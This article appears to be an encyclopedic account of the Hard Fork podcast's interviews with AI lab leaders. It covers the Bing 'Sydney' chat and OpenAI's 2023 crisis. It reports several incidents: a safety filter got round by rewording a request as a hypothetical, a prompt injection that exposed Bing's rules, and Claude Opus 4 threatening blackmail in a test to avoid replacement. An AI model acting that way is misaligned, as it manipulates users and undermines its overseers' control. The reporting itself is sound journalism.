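# AI lab leaders on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

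## The podcast, its hosts and the Bing "Sydney" conversation

*Hard Fork* is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026. On the show, they interviewed the heads of three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time): Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

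ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, systems that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The guests spend much of the interviews discussing where such systems lead, and they often use two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, though each guest has his own definition. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as its makers, its users and society intend.

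Roose and Newton first pitched a show about Web 3.0, meme stocks and the metaverse, called "Not Gonna Make It", as Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times*, his farewell essay of June 2026. The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher, another technology journalist, left her own Times podcast, and Roose and Newton got the vacant feed. The name they settled on, Hard Fork, is cryptocurrency jargon for a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it in two. But crypto was already in decline when the show began, as Newton wrote in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026), and one of the first episodes covered the collapse of the exchange FTX. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the run, and from then on the hosts gave AI more time than any other story.

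In June 2026 Roose expected to finish in August, but he and Newton made their last episode on 18 September. They left to run their own company, Machine Gods Media, which they own equally. Its first product is *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show about AI, planned for October. NPR, the American public radio network, handles distribution and advertising sales, as Flynn and Fischer reported in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* (2026). The Times continued *Hard Fork*. Max Read, who writes a technology newsletter, took over in October as guest host "for the next few months", according to the podcast's episode notes.

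### The interviews and the hosts' conflicts of interest

Roose counted two interviews with Altman, two with Amodei and three with Hassabis. His count leaves out Altman's first appearance, alongside Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, on The New York Times' *Bing's Revenge + Google's AI Faceplant* (2023). That episode came out on 10 February, three days after Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology. Other guests have included Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, which owns DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which has invested billions in OpenAI.

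| Date | Guest | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Sam Altman, with Kevin Scott of Microsoft | Relaunch of Bing |
| March 2023 | Sundar Pichai | Release of Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei | Shortly after the release of Claude 2 |
| November 2023 | Sam Altman | Recorded two days before OpenAI's board dismissed him |
| February 2024 | Demis Hassabis | Shortly after the release of Gemini 1.5 |
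| February 2025 | Dario Amodei | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| May 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Google's annual developer conference |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, with Brad Lightcap of OpenAI | First *Hard Fork Live*, in San Francisco |
| November 2025 | Demis Hassabis, with Josh Woodward of Google | Release of Gemini 3 |
| May 2026 | Sundar Pichai | A return visit, three years after the first |
| June 2026 | Satya Nadella | Three years after the Bing relaunch |

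The hosts have disclosed two conflicts of interest. The first is that Newton's partner works at Anthropic. Newton mentioned this in *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, his Platformer account of the June 2025 live show, where he referred to his partner as his boyfriend. By 2026 he was disclosing that his fiancé worked there. The second is that the Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over alleged copyright violations. StationLM, a site that summarises podcasts, lists the AI search company Perplexity as another target. The Times filed the OpenAI suit in December 2023, so only the last of Altman's three appearances came after it. Together, the conflicts give listeners some reason to watch for gentler treatment of Amodei and harsher treatment of Altman.

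### Two hours with Bing

Four months into the podcast's run, Roose became part of the story he was covering. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft had announced a new Bing that could write full answers and hold a conversation (Microsoft, 2023). It used a large language model from OpenAI. At the launch, Microsoft would say only that the model was more advanced than GPT-3.5, the one behind ChatGPT, according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4. Bing also ran web searches and passed the results to the model as extra text so that it could use current information. Microsoft's code name for the chatbot during development was Sydney.

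At first, only a limited group of testers, including Roose, had access. In an admiring first column on the new Bing, he wrote that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He told The Ringer (2023) that he then began to see screenshots from people testing the limits of what the chatbot would say. On the evening of 14 February, he tested those limits himself. The conversation lasted two hours and came to about 10,000 words. The Times published all of it alongside his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023).

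Roose sent 61 messages. Early on, he asked for the chatbot's code name and operating instructions, both of which were already online, and it politely refused. When he asked what new ability it would like, it said it would like to see images, perhaps of the Northern Lights. In his fifteenth message, he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that a person represses. The chatbot mostly summarized Jung from the web and hedged its reply with "I'm just a chat mode." Roose then told it to tap into its shadow self and be as unfiltered as possible. Its next reply began with a disclaimer that this was "not the real me", followed by a series of short sentences about being tired of rules, including "I want to be alive."

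Roose then asked which destructive acts a shadow self might enjoy. A list appeared, but a stock error message soon replaced it, because Microsoft's safety filter acted on text that the model had already produced. When Roose reworded the question as a pure hypothetical that broke no rules, the new list, which included hacking and misinformation, stayed on the screen. He also asked about the shadow self's "ultimate fantasy", and the model produced a passage about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes before the filter was triggered again. When Roose pressed on, "as a friend", the replies turned hostile, with accusations of manipulation and a plea to end the conversation.

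He apologised, and the conversation became friendly again. Over the next dozen messages he sympathised with the chatbot about engineers who supposedly hid their real names from it, and told it that he trusted and liked it. The chatbot then offered to tell him a secret, and in reply to his 44th message it wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you."

Roose spent most of his remaining messages trying to change the subject. He mentioned his wife, then films, then programming languages, but Sydney returned to love in every answer. In one, it insisted that he and his wife had just had a "boring" Valentine's Day dinner. When he asked for help buying a rake, it wrote several matter-of-fact paragraphs about tines and handles, but two messages later it was declaring its love again.

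The hosts discussed all this on air on 17 February. The notes to The New York Times' *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023) describe Microsoft's search tool as more powerful and more unsettling than the hosts had thought. In the following week's episode, they took the view that Bing was not sentient but was more than glorified autocomplete. Roose took a similar view in his column, writing that Sydney was not sentient and that the model was guessing at suitable answers. He had previously thought the main danger of such systems was factual error, but he now worried more that they would learn to influence people, sometimes towards harmful acts.

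### Why long conversations go astray

A chatbot's character comes from its training and from written instructions. After a model has learned to predict text, engineers train it further to make some kinds of reply more likely. The company also puts instructions, which users do not normally see, before every conversation. To reply, the model takes in all the text so far, including the instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. It computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure does not guarantee that the instructions will continue to influence the replies as strongly as the text grows.

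At the start of a conversation, the model has little to go on besides its instructions. By Roose's 44th message, it also had thousands of words of increasingly intimate talk. In a lot of human writing, two speakers who have quarrelled, made up and promised to trust each other then fall in love, and the model may have followed that pattern. Roose similarly suggested that the model might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies had made an unhinged answer more likely.

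Microsoft gave its explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. It put the post out on the Wednesday night, as GeekWire reported, a day after Roose's conversation and hours before his column. Sessions of 15 or more questions, the company wrote, could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside "our designed tone". It offered two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the tone of the person asking. Scott, whom Roose interviewed that same Wednesday, admitted that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. In general, he said, the more a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. (Hallucination is the usual term for a model's confident inventions.)

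The threshold of 15 questions fits the transcript almost exactly, since that is where Jung comes up. Mirroring also explains the first hour well, because the model gave dark answers when Roose asked for them and was friendly when he offered friendship. It explains the second hour much less well, because Roose was then cool, sceptical and trying to talk about films, and a model copying his tone should have cooled down too. The model's own output is a likelier cause. Roose typed a line or two at a time and got back several paragraphs, so by then most of the text the model was continuing was its own. The late replies look stuck on that earlier phrasing, and nearly all of them end by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked the model. The request for a rake probably worked because it brought in a block of new text from the web.

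Other details make it hard to read the transcript as a confession. When asked about the people who built it, the chatbot came up with engineers called Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in computer science examples. It also described a picture of a failed cake that it said Alice had shown it, although it had earlier wished that it could see pictures.

### What Microsoft changed

On 17 February, the day after the column, Microsoft limited Bing to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) attributed the change to a flurry of incidents involving researchers and journalists. Microsoft told its testers about the cap in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text so that the model would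 not get "confused". Microsoft wrote that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The cap would certainly have stopped Roose, who asked to see the chatbot's rules in his fifth message, ten messages before Jung came up. It kept users from talking long enough to encounter the model's tendencies, but it didn't change them. People who liked long conversations complained. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 chats a day and promised to raise them further, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

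### Could Microsoft have found this in the lab?

Scott called the conversation "part of the learning process" and told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft put it more mildly in its first-week post, writing that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab". That weekend, Altman argued on Twitter that people needed time to adjust to AI tools, which he thought would enter society quickly (Fortune, 2023). He wrote that the current tools were not very scary, but that "potentially scary ones" might not be far off. OpenAI has long cited the need for time to adjust as a reason for releasing its systems early and in stages. The company also published a post that week on how AI systems should behave, and Mollman (2023) described OpenAI and Microsoft as trying to reassure the public.

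Scott's claim is too strong for this case. Roose used only a chat window, one evening and an idea from Jung, and Microsoft could have paid someone to do the same at little cost. Scott said the vast majority of test interactions were shorter and more focused than Roose's, so the testing did not adequately cover long, open-ended conversations.

Sydney had unsettled users months before the February relaunch, Fortune (2023) reported on 24 February. In the days between the relaunch and Roose's column, other testers had also got into arguments with the chatbot or received threats from it. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) collects the reports from those weeks, including one of a "prompt injection" attack, in which a user types text that the model treats as a new instruction. The attack got Bing to reveal its hidden rules. The complaints from before the relaunch partly support Scott, because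 they too came from outside users, and they are a reason to test with such users. But those users were in a smaller trial, which makes it harder to say that Microsoft needed the February launch to find the problem.

A lab would have struggled to learn how people would use the chatbot. Microsoft wrote that it had not fully envisioned chat as "social entertainment". A tester can establish that a two-hour conversation goes wrong, but not how many people will want one. The 1% figure came from real use, and it matters at scale because 1% of a million conversations is 10,000. Publicity also got results quickly, as Microsoft had a cap in place a day after the column.

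Altman's argument is stronger because it does not depend on what a lab can find. Even if Microsoft had known everything about Sydney in advance, most people would still not have known that a search engine could talk like that.

### Ridicule and reply

A fair number of people thought Roose had been fooled. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023), McGregor reads the chat log as improvised theatre, where each player accepts what the other offers and builds on it. On that reading, Roose himself introduced the shadow self, the secrecy and the friendship, and the chatbot built on them.

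Much of the log supports this, and Roose had already conceded some of it in his column, where he wrote that he pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that most users would never spend two hours on existential questions. The charge of credulity fits his vocabulary, such as "split personality" and "obsessive stalker", better than it fits his conclusions. His worry about influence also remains even if the chatbot was only improvising. A chatbot that will play any scene and won't drop it when asked could harm someone lonelier or more suggestible than Roose.

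Newton answered the ridicule in September 2026, in his farewell to the show. He wrote that the Bing conversation "brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream" and that the mockery was an early example of commentators trying hard to deny that anything important was happening with language models. Newton is not a neutral judge of his co-host's most famous story. The conversation did attract attention, as the Times put it on the front page and Microsoft changed the product within a day. But AI safety may have taken longer to become a mainstream topic. The hosts called their last episode, recorded three and a half years after Sydney, "A.I. Safety Goes Mainstream", and promised to explain why everyone was "suddenly" talking about it.

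## Sam Altman before his dismissal and after his return

Roose and Newton interviewed Sam Altman on Wednesday 15 November 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old. OpenAI's board dismissed him that Friday, and the hosts released the interview the following Monday in an episode called *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman*.

### AGI, risk and regulation in 2023

Altman called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless" term, although OpenAI's charter commits the company to building AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The term also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let the company limit Microsoft's access to its products once it declared that it had reached AGI. By June 2025, Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove that clause, as Platformer noted.

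Altman's own test was whether a system could do original science. He borrowed an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time: Isaac Newton invented calculus, while the models of 2023 could explain calculus but showed no sign of inventing anything like it. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which is substantial progress towards meeting the test. But calculus introduced new concepts as well as proofs, so people can still argue about whether models have fully met it.

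Altman did not expect AI to cause human extinction, but he thought carelessness could be "disastrous". Six months earlier he had signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two positions are compatible if he thought extinction was unlikely but the stakes were enormous. He rejected both developing AI in secret and going "all gas, no brakes".

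Altman wanted governments to regulate only frontier models, and to base the rules on a model's capabilities, not the computing power used to train it. Two weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can check a number like that before training starts. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, and as engineers find more efficient methods, models below the threshold can come to do what only models above it could do before. A capability threshold is based on the danger itself, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. However, somebody has to design a test for each danger, and the developer gets the result only after building the model.

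### Superalignment

Altman also discussed superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems that are much smarter than the people supervising them. Companies commonly align a chatbot by having people rate its answers and training it to give more answers like the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a program too long and strange for anyone to check, raters will reward it if it looks right, whether or not it is.

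In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the problem within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and give it much of the work. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, tested a small version of the problem. A model of roughly GPT-2's ability took the place of human supervisors and labelled training examples for the far stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed much better than the weaker model, reaching close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, but still fell short of what it could do with correct labels.

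OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly on specialised chips. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to this. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

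Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while another said it had existed from the start. If the last source is right, the team was already short of chips when Altman talked about its work on the show.

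### Five days in November

The board's statement of 17 November gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Roose and Newton made the first of three emergency episodes within a day. At that point they did not know what Altman had been less than candid about.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Brockman recalled on the interview podcast Farnam Street that by the next morning a group at Altman's house was designing a backup company called Phoenix. Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed. The board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it. The second episode, which included the interview, described the situation at this point, and its account was out of date within two days. More than 700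 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it.

The third episode, on 22 November, covered the agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board. The old board had still given no example of the conduct behind its decision to dismiss him. The hosts also did not know that Sutskever had written the directors a long memo about Altman, or that one of the main sources for the memo was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board first made interim chief executive.

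### The board's reasons

Much of the evidence came out in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman and the company in 2024 over its move away from non-profit status, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The 52-page document also accused Altman of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said he had changed sides during the crisis to keep the company from being destroyed.

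Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). On a podcast in 2024, she had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

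Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told her the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In one of her examples, reported by TechYes (2026), Altman and another executive, Jason Kwon, gave her conflicting accounts of whether a model had to go through OpenAI's internal safety board, so she sent it through as a precaution. In 2023 she told staff that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to Fortune (2025), which drew on reporting by journalist Karen Hao.

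Altman denied being dishonest. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

These accounts agree, but they are not fully independent. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, as does Dario Amodei, who kept notes on Altman while working at OpenAI. But Sutskever also holds a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company. Toner's account is the most credible because she had no rival company to promote.

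On 18 May 2026 the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his claims, as Gulf News reported in *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). The judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

An outside investigation could have settled the matter earlier. The departing directors had insisted on one as a condition of leaving, and a law firm finished it in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary of about 800 words, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the investigators never wrote a full report. A member of the new board told Farrow and Marantz that a written report "was not needed".

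In the *Hard Fork* episode of 10 April 2026, transcribed as StationLM's *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), Farrow and Marantz discussed their 16,000-word *New Yorker* article on Altman. Marantz, who disclosed that he and Roose were old friends, said that there was no single decisive piece of evidence against Altman and that the case rested on many smaller incidents. Farrow said that a remarkable number of people who had worked with Altman complained that he lied "about things big and small". The two also found that Musk's intermediaries were spreading unsubstantiated stories about Altman, and they agreed with Newton that he was the target of a real smear campaign.

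The hosts disagreed about how to read all this. Newton thought that every reporter who looked into Altman found much the same story. Roose objected that he knew plenty of Altman's admirers, who tended to defend him in private while his critics spoke in public. He also asked why a chief executive's character should matter, since an honest person could still release a dangerous model. Farrow replied that OpenAI's founders had thought character mattered a lot, and had set up a non-profit partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Farrow considered the lack of outside rules a bigger problem than Altman himself.

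When they released the 2023 interview, the hosts suggested that it helped explain why Altman was controversial inside OpenAI. It does so partly, since Altman thought extinction unlikely and wanted to keep putting products in people's hands, while colleagues such as Leike came to believe that products were crowding out safety work. But the directors' complaint was about trust. OpenAI's summary of the investigation ruled out product safety and the pace of development as causes of the dismissal, although the company had an obvious interest in that finding. If Altman told different colleagues different things, an interview with two outsiders was unlikely to reveal it. On Superalignment, however, anyone can compare a public promise with what the team received.

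### The live interview of June 2025

Altman next came on the show on 24 June 2025, in front of about 700 people at the first *Hard Fork Live* in San Francisco. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, joined him. Backstage, Altman told Newton, "I don't strike first", but added that he did strike back. He and Lightcap then walked on several minutes early, while the hosts were still introducing them. Altman soon asked whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy".

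Altman was referring to the Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. The paper's lawyers wanted OpenAI to keep users' chat logs, including those users had deleted, because the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing Times articles. Altman had a fair point about privacy, but the suit was not about privacy, and neither host was involved in it. He pressed them for their personal opinions anyway, and Roose asked whether Altman was trying to get him fired.

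The hosts later concluded that nobody backstage had sent the executives out and that the two had made the entrance to rattle their interviewers. They said on *Hard Fork* that Altman emailed an apology that night, calling himself "such an asshole". Newton took the episode as a sign that Altman now followed only his own rules. One stunt is weak evidence for that, and Newton may have a conflict of interest because his partner works at Anthropic. Still, Altman's position had changed since 2023, when he answered to a board willing to dismiss him.

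The hosts asked Altman about an essay in which he had written that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He said OpenAI had no superintelligence "in the basement". He had used the event horizon phrase to mean that people had quickly got used to models that most experts would have laughed at five years before, and that several more years of extreme progress were "pretty much on lock". He expected models to do meaningful science and AI research, which was the test he had set in 2023.

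### Jobs

Altman and Lightcap both disagreed when asked about Amodei's recent warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lightcap said that OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had seen no evidence of companies replacing entry-level workers wholesale. In his experience, employers worried more about people who had done a routine job for 30 years and would not learn the new tools, while workers in their twenties were the most fluent with them.

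Altman accepted that whole categories of jobs might disappear, that this would be painful, and that it would happen faster than in earlier technological shifts. But he thought human demand was limitless. He said companies that had planned to hire fewer programmers were finding they wanted more, because each could now produce so much more software. He also expected social inertia to slow the change, even if the technology was ready.

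Inertia is the better of these arguments, and it bears directly on Amodei's dates. The lack of evidence in mid-2025 was a poor guide to what would happen by 2030, particularly if progress was as certain as Altman had just claimed. Lightcap had also weakened his own case earlier in the conversation by describing a company that would have no entry-level jobs. His measure of business in the age of superintelligence was one person running a company with billions of dollars in revenue, with sales, engineering and accounting "built into the system".

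Two months later, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This is far short of half of all entry-level jobs, and the study could not rule out every other cause, but the finding conflicts with Lightcap's view of which workers were at risk.

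### Regulation and reliability, two years on

Roose reminded Altman that he had asked Congress for more regulation in 2023 and for a light touch in 2025, and that he now supported a federal law to override state rules on AI. Altman said that he still wanted some regulation, aimed at "the really risky capabilities", which is close to what he had said in November 2023. But he had become something like "jaded" about lawmakers' ability to keep up, and he feared that a detailed law would take three years to write and be out of date by the time it passed. He also said that a patchwork of state laws would make it very hard to offer services.

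The worry about speed is reasonable, but it supports flexible rules more than it supports blocking state laws before Congress has passed any. Blocking them would have left most of the field without rules until Congress acted. A week after the interview, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill.

Altman had been too optimistic about reliability. In June 2023 he told an audience in Delhi that the hallucination problem would be much improved within a year and a half or two years. Almost exactly two years later, Roose complained on stage that o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model, lied more than its predecessors. Altman conceded that the problem "did get a little bit worse" between o1 and o3, but the hallucination rate had roughly doubled on OpenAI's own test of questions about public figures, from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3. He promised that the next generation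 would be much better, and by OpenAI's measurements it was. The company reported that GPT-5, released that August, made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 when reasoning.

### Users in crisis

By mid-2025 there were many reports of chatbots drawing people into conspiracy theories or apparent mystical experiences. The hosts asked Altman whether this could be stopped, and whether ChatGPT should warn users that they were not talking to God. He said that the model already gave such warnings, suggested professional help, and tried to cut off conversations that were heading towards such beliefs. But he said some users complained that OpenAI had changed the model, then rewrote their settings to get round the change. He admitted that OpenAI had not "figured out how a warning gets through" to someone on the edge of a psychotic break.

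In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. This does not mean ChatGPT caused their condition, since many would have been ill anyway, but a warning would have to reach that many people.

### Agents and persuasion

In 2023 Altman also said it would be a bad idea to release powerful agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, onto the internet. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. On stage that June, Altman said he wanted copies of o3 working constantly in the background, drafting replies and finishing his to-do list, but he did not want to go to sleep and have o3 "taking actions for me". In July OpenAI released a more capable ChatGPT agent, and Altman advised against trusting it with high-stakes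 tasks or much personal information. So he had moved from opposing the release of agents to accepting it with a person approving each step.

The danger he had pointed to was real. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies so they could repair their systems. The hosts noted on *Hard Fork* that week that no regulator had required this. Each company was left to decide for itself whether to apply the caution Altman had expressed in 2023.

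His other prediction, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it was superhuman in general, has held up well. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. GPT-4 was already on sale when Altman gave his 2023 interview, and nobody thought it was better than people at everything. In the cases that worried the hosts in June 2025, ChatGPT had mostly agreed with users rather than debated them.

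## Dario Amodei on building the technology he warns about

Dario Amodei led the teams at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left in 2020 with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they started Anthropic. He first appeared on Hard Fork on 21 July 2023, in *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety*, ten days after Anthropic released Claude 2. Roose had just spent several weeks inside the company, which had invited him after his conversation with Bing. Many of Anthropic's 160 employees were frightened of what they were making. One told Roose there was a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade.

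The episode was about this anxiety and why AI is so hard to build safely. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) had already published the reasons Amodei gave him for building it anyway.

### The case for building it

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws, which predict a model's capability from the data and computing power used to train it. They expected models to keep improving as long as companies kept making them bigger. But Amodei said in a July 2023 stage interview, published in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), that scaling alone does not give a model good values, so someone had to work on safety separately.

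The founders considered doing that work on other companies' models, but decided they needed powerful models of their own. A weak model can't carry out an elaborate deception or give useful help with a bioweapon, so researchers can't learn much from it about preventing either. Roose compared the problem to studying Formula 1 crashes in a Subaru. Frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so Anthropic needed investors, who expect products. Amodei also had a safety argument for selling products. If Anthropic solved every safety problem but never released anything, he told Roose, the models people were using "aren't actually the safe ones".

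Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models carried existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei answered that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who didn't care would be left building it. Roose found this the weakest of Amodei's arguments, because it assumed that Anthropic's motives would stay pure even when safety began to hurt its business.

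The thought experiment has another gap. It shows that it would be bad if every careful person refused, but Anthropic's entry also added a competitor, and even a company in second place pushes the leader to move faster. Anthropic could point to some restraint in 2022, when it built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of misuse. But holding back matters less to the race once a company is in the lead. By June 2026, in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic as the AI company with the highest revenue and valuation.

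His other answer is what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices pressure the rest to match them. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. The British government was asking companies for such policies at the same time, so the later policies can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

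### Constitutional AI and interpretability

Anthropic's main training method at the time was constitutional AI, which its researchers had described in December 2022. The method uses a written list of principles, the constitution, which in 2023 borrowed from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the first stage of training, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the one that better fits the principles, and further training makes such answers more likely.

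The method replaces most of the human ratings of harmfulness, which makes it cheaper and offers a partial way round the limits of human raters, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team was working on. Engineers can also read the written criticisms to see where the model has misapplied a principle. Amodei used the method to illustrate his claim that in AI "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled", since a model has to understand language well to recognise that it is breaking a rule.

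Roose said he had "no clue if it works". He found Claude about as good as its rivals, with slightly stronger guardrails and a tendency to preach. The AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges, and good behaviour in training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. In a May 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic invented a company whose engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the planned replacement shared its values. By January 2026 Anthropic had moved from a list of rules towards a fuller account of the values it wanted Claude to have. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's goal was that by the end of the year Claude would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution.

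Mechanistic interpretability is a way of checking a model without relying on what it writes. A language model is a huge set of numbers, and its engineers do not choose what each one does. Researchers try to work out which patterns of internal activity correspond to which concepts, and how those patterns combine to produce an answer. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained a second, simpler network to separate this activity into "features", each of which responds to something a person can recognise. They found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

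Researchers hope to eventually find deception or a hidden goal in the same way. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also thought very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates, such systems might arrive before the tool for inspecting them.

### February 2025: "a shock to people"

Amodei returned to Hard Fork on 28 February 2025, the week Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. Millions of copies would make up what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In a March column, Roose wrote that Amodei had told him AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything" were a year or two away. Anthropic gave similar dates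 in its statement on the February AI summit in Paris, possibly 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

The summit had disappointed him because he thought officials and company leaders there were not taking the pace of progress seriously. He advised them, "Don't look like a fool in retrospect" (quoted in Reece, 2025). In Hard Fork's *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025), he said of the public, "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens."

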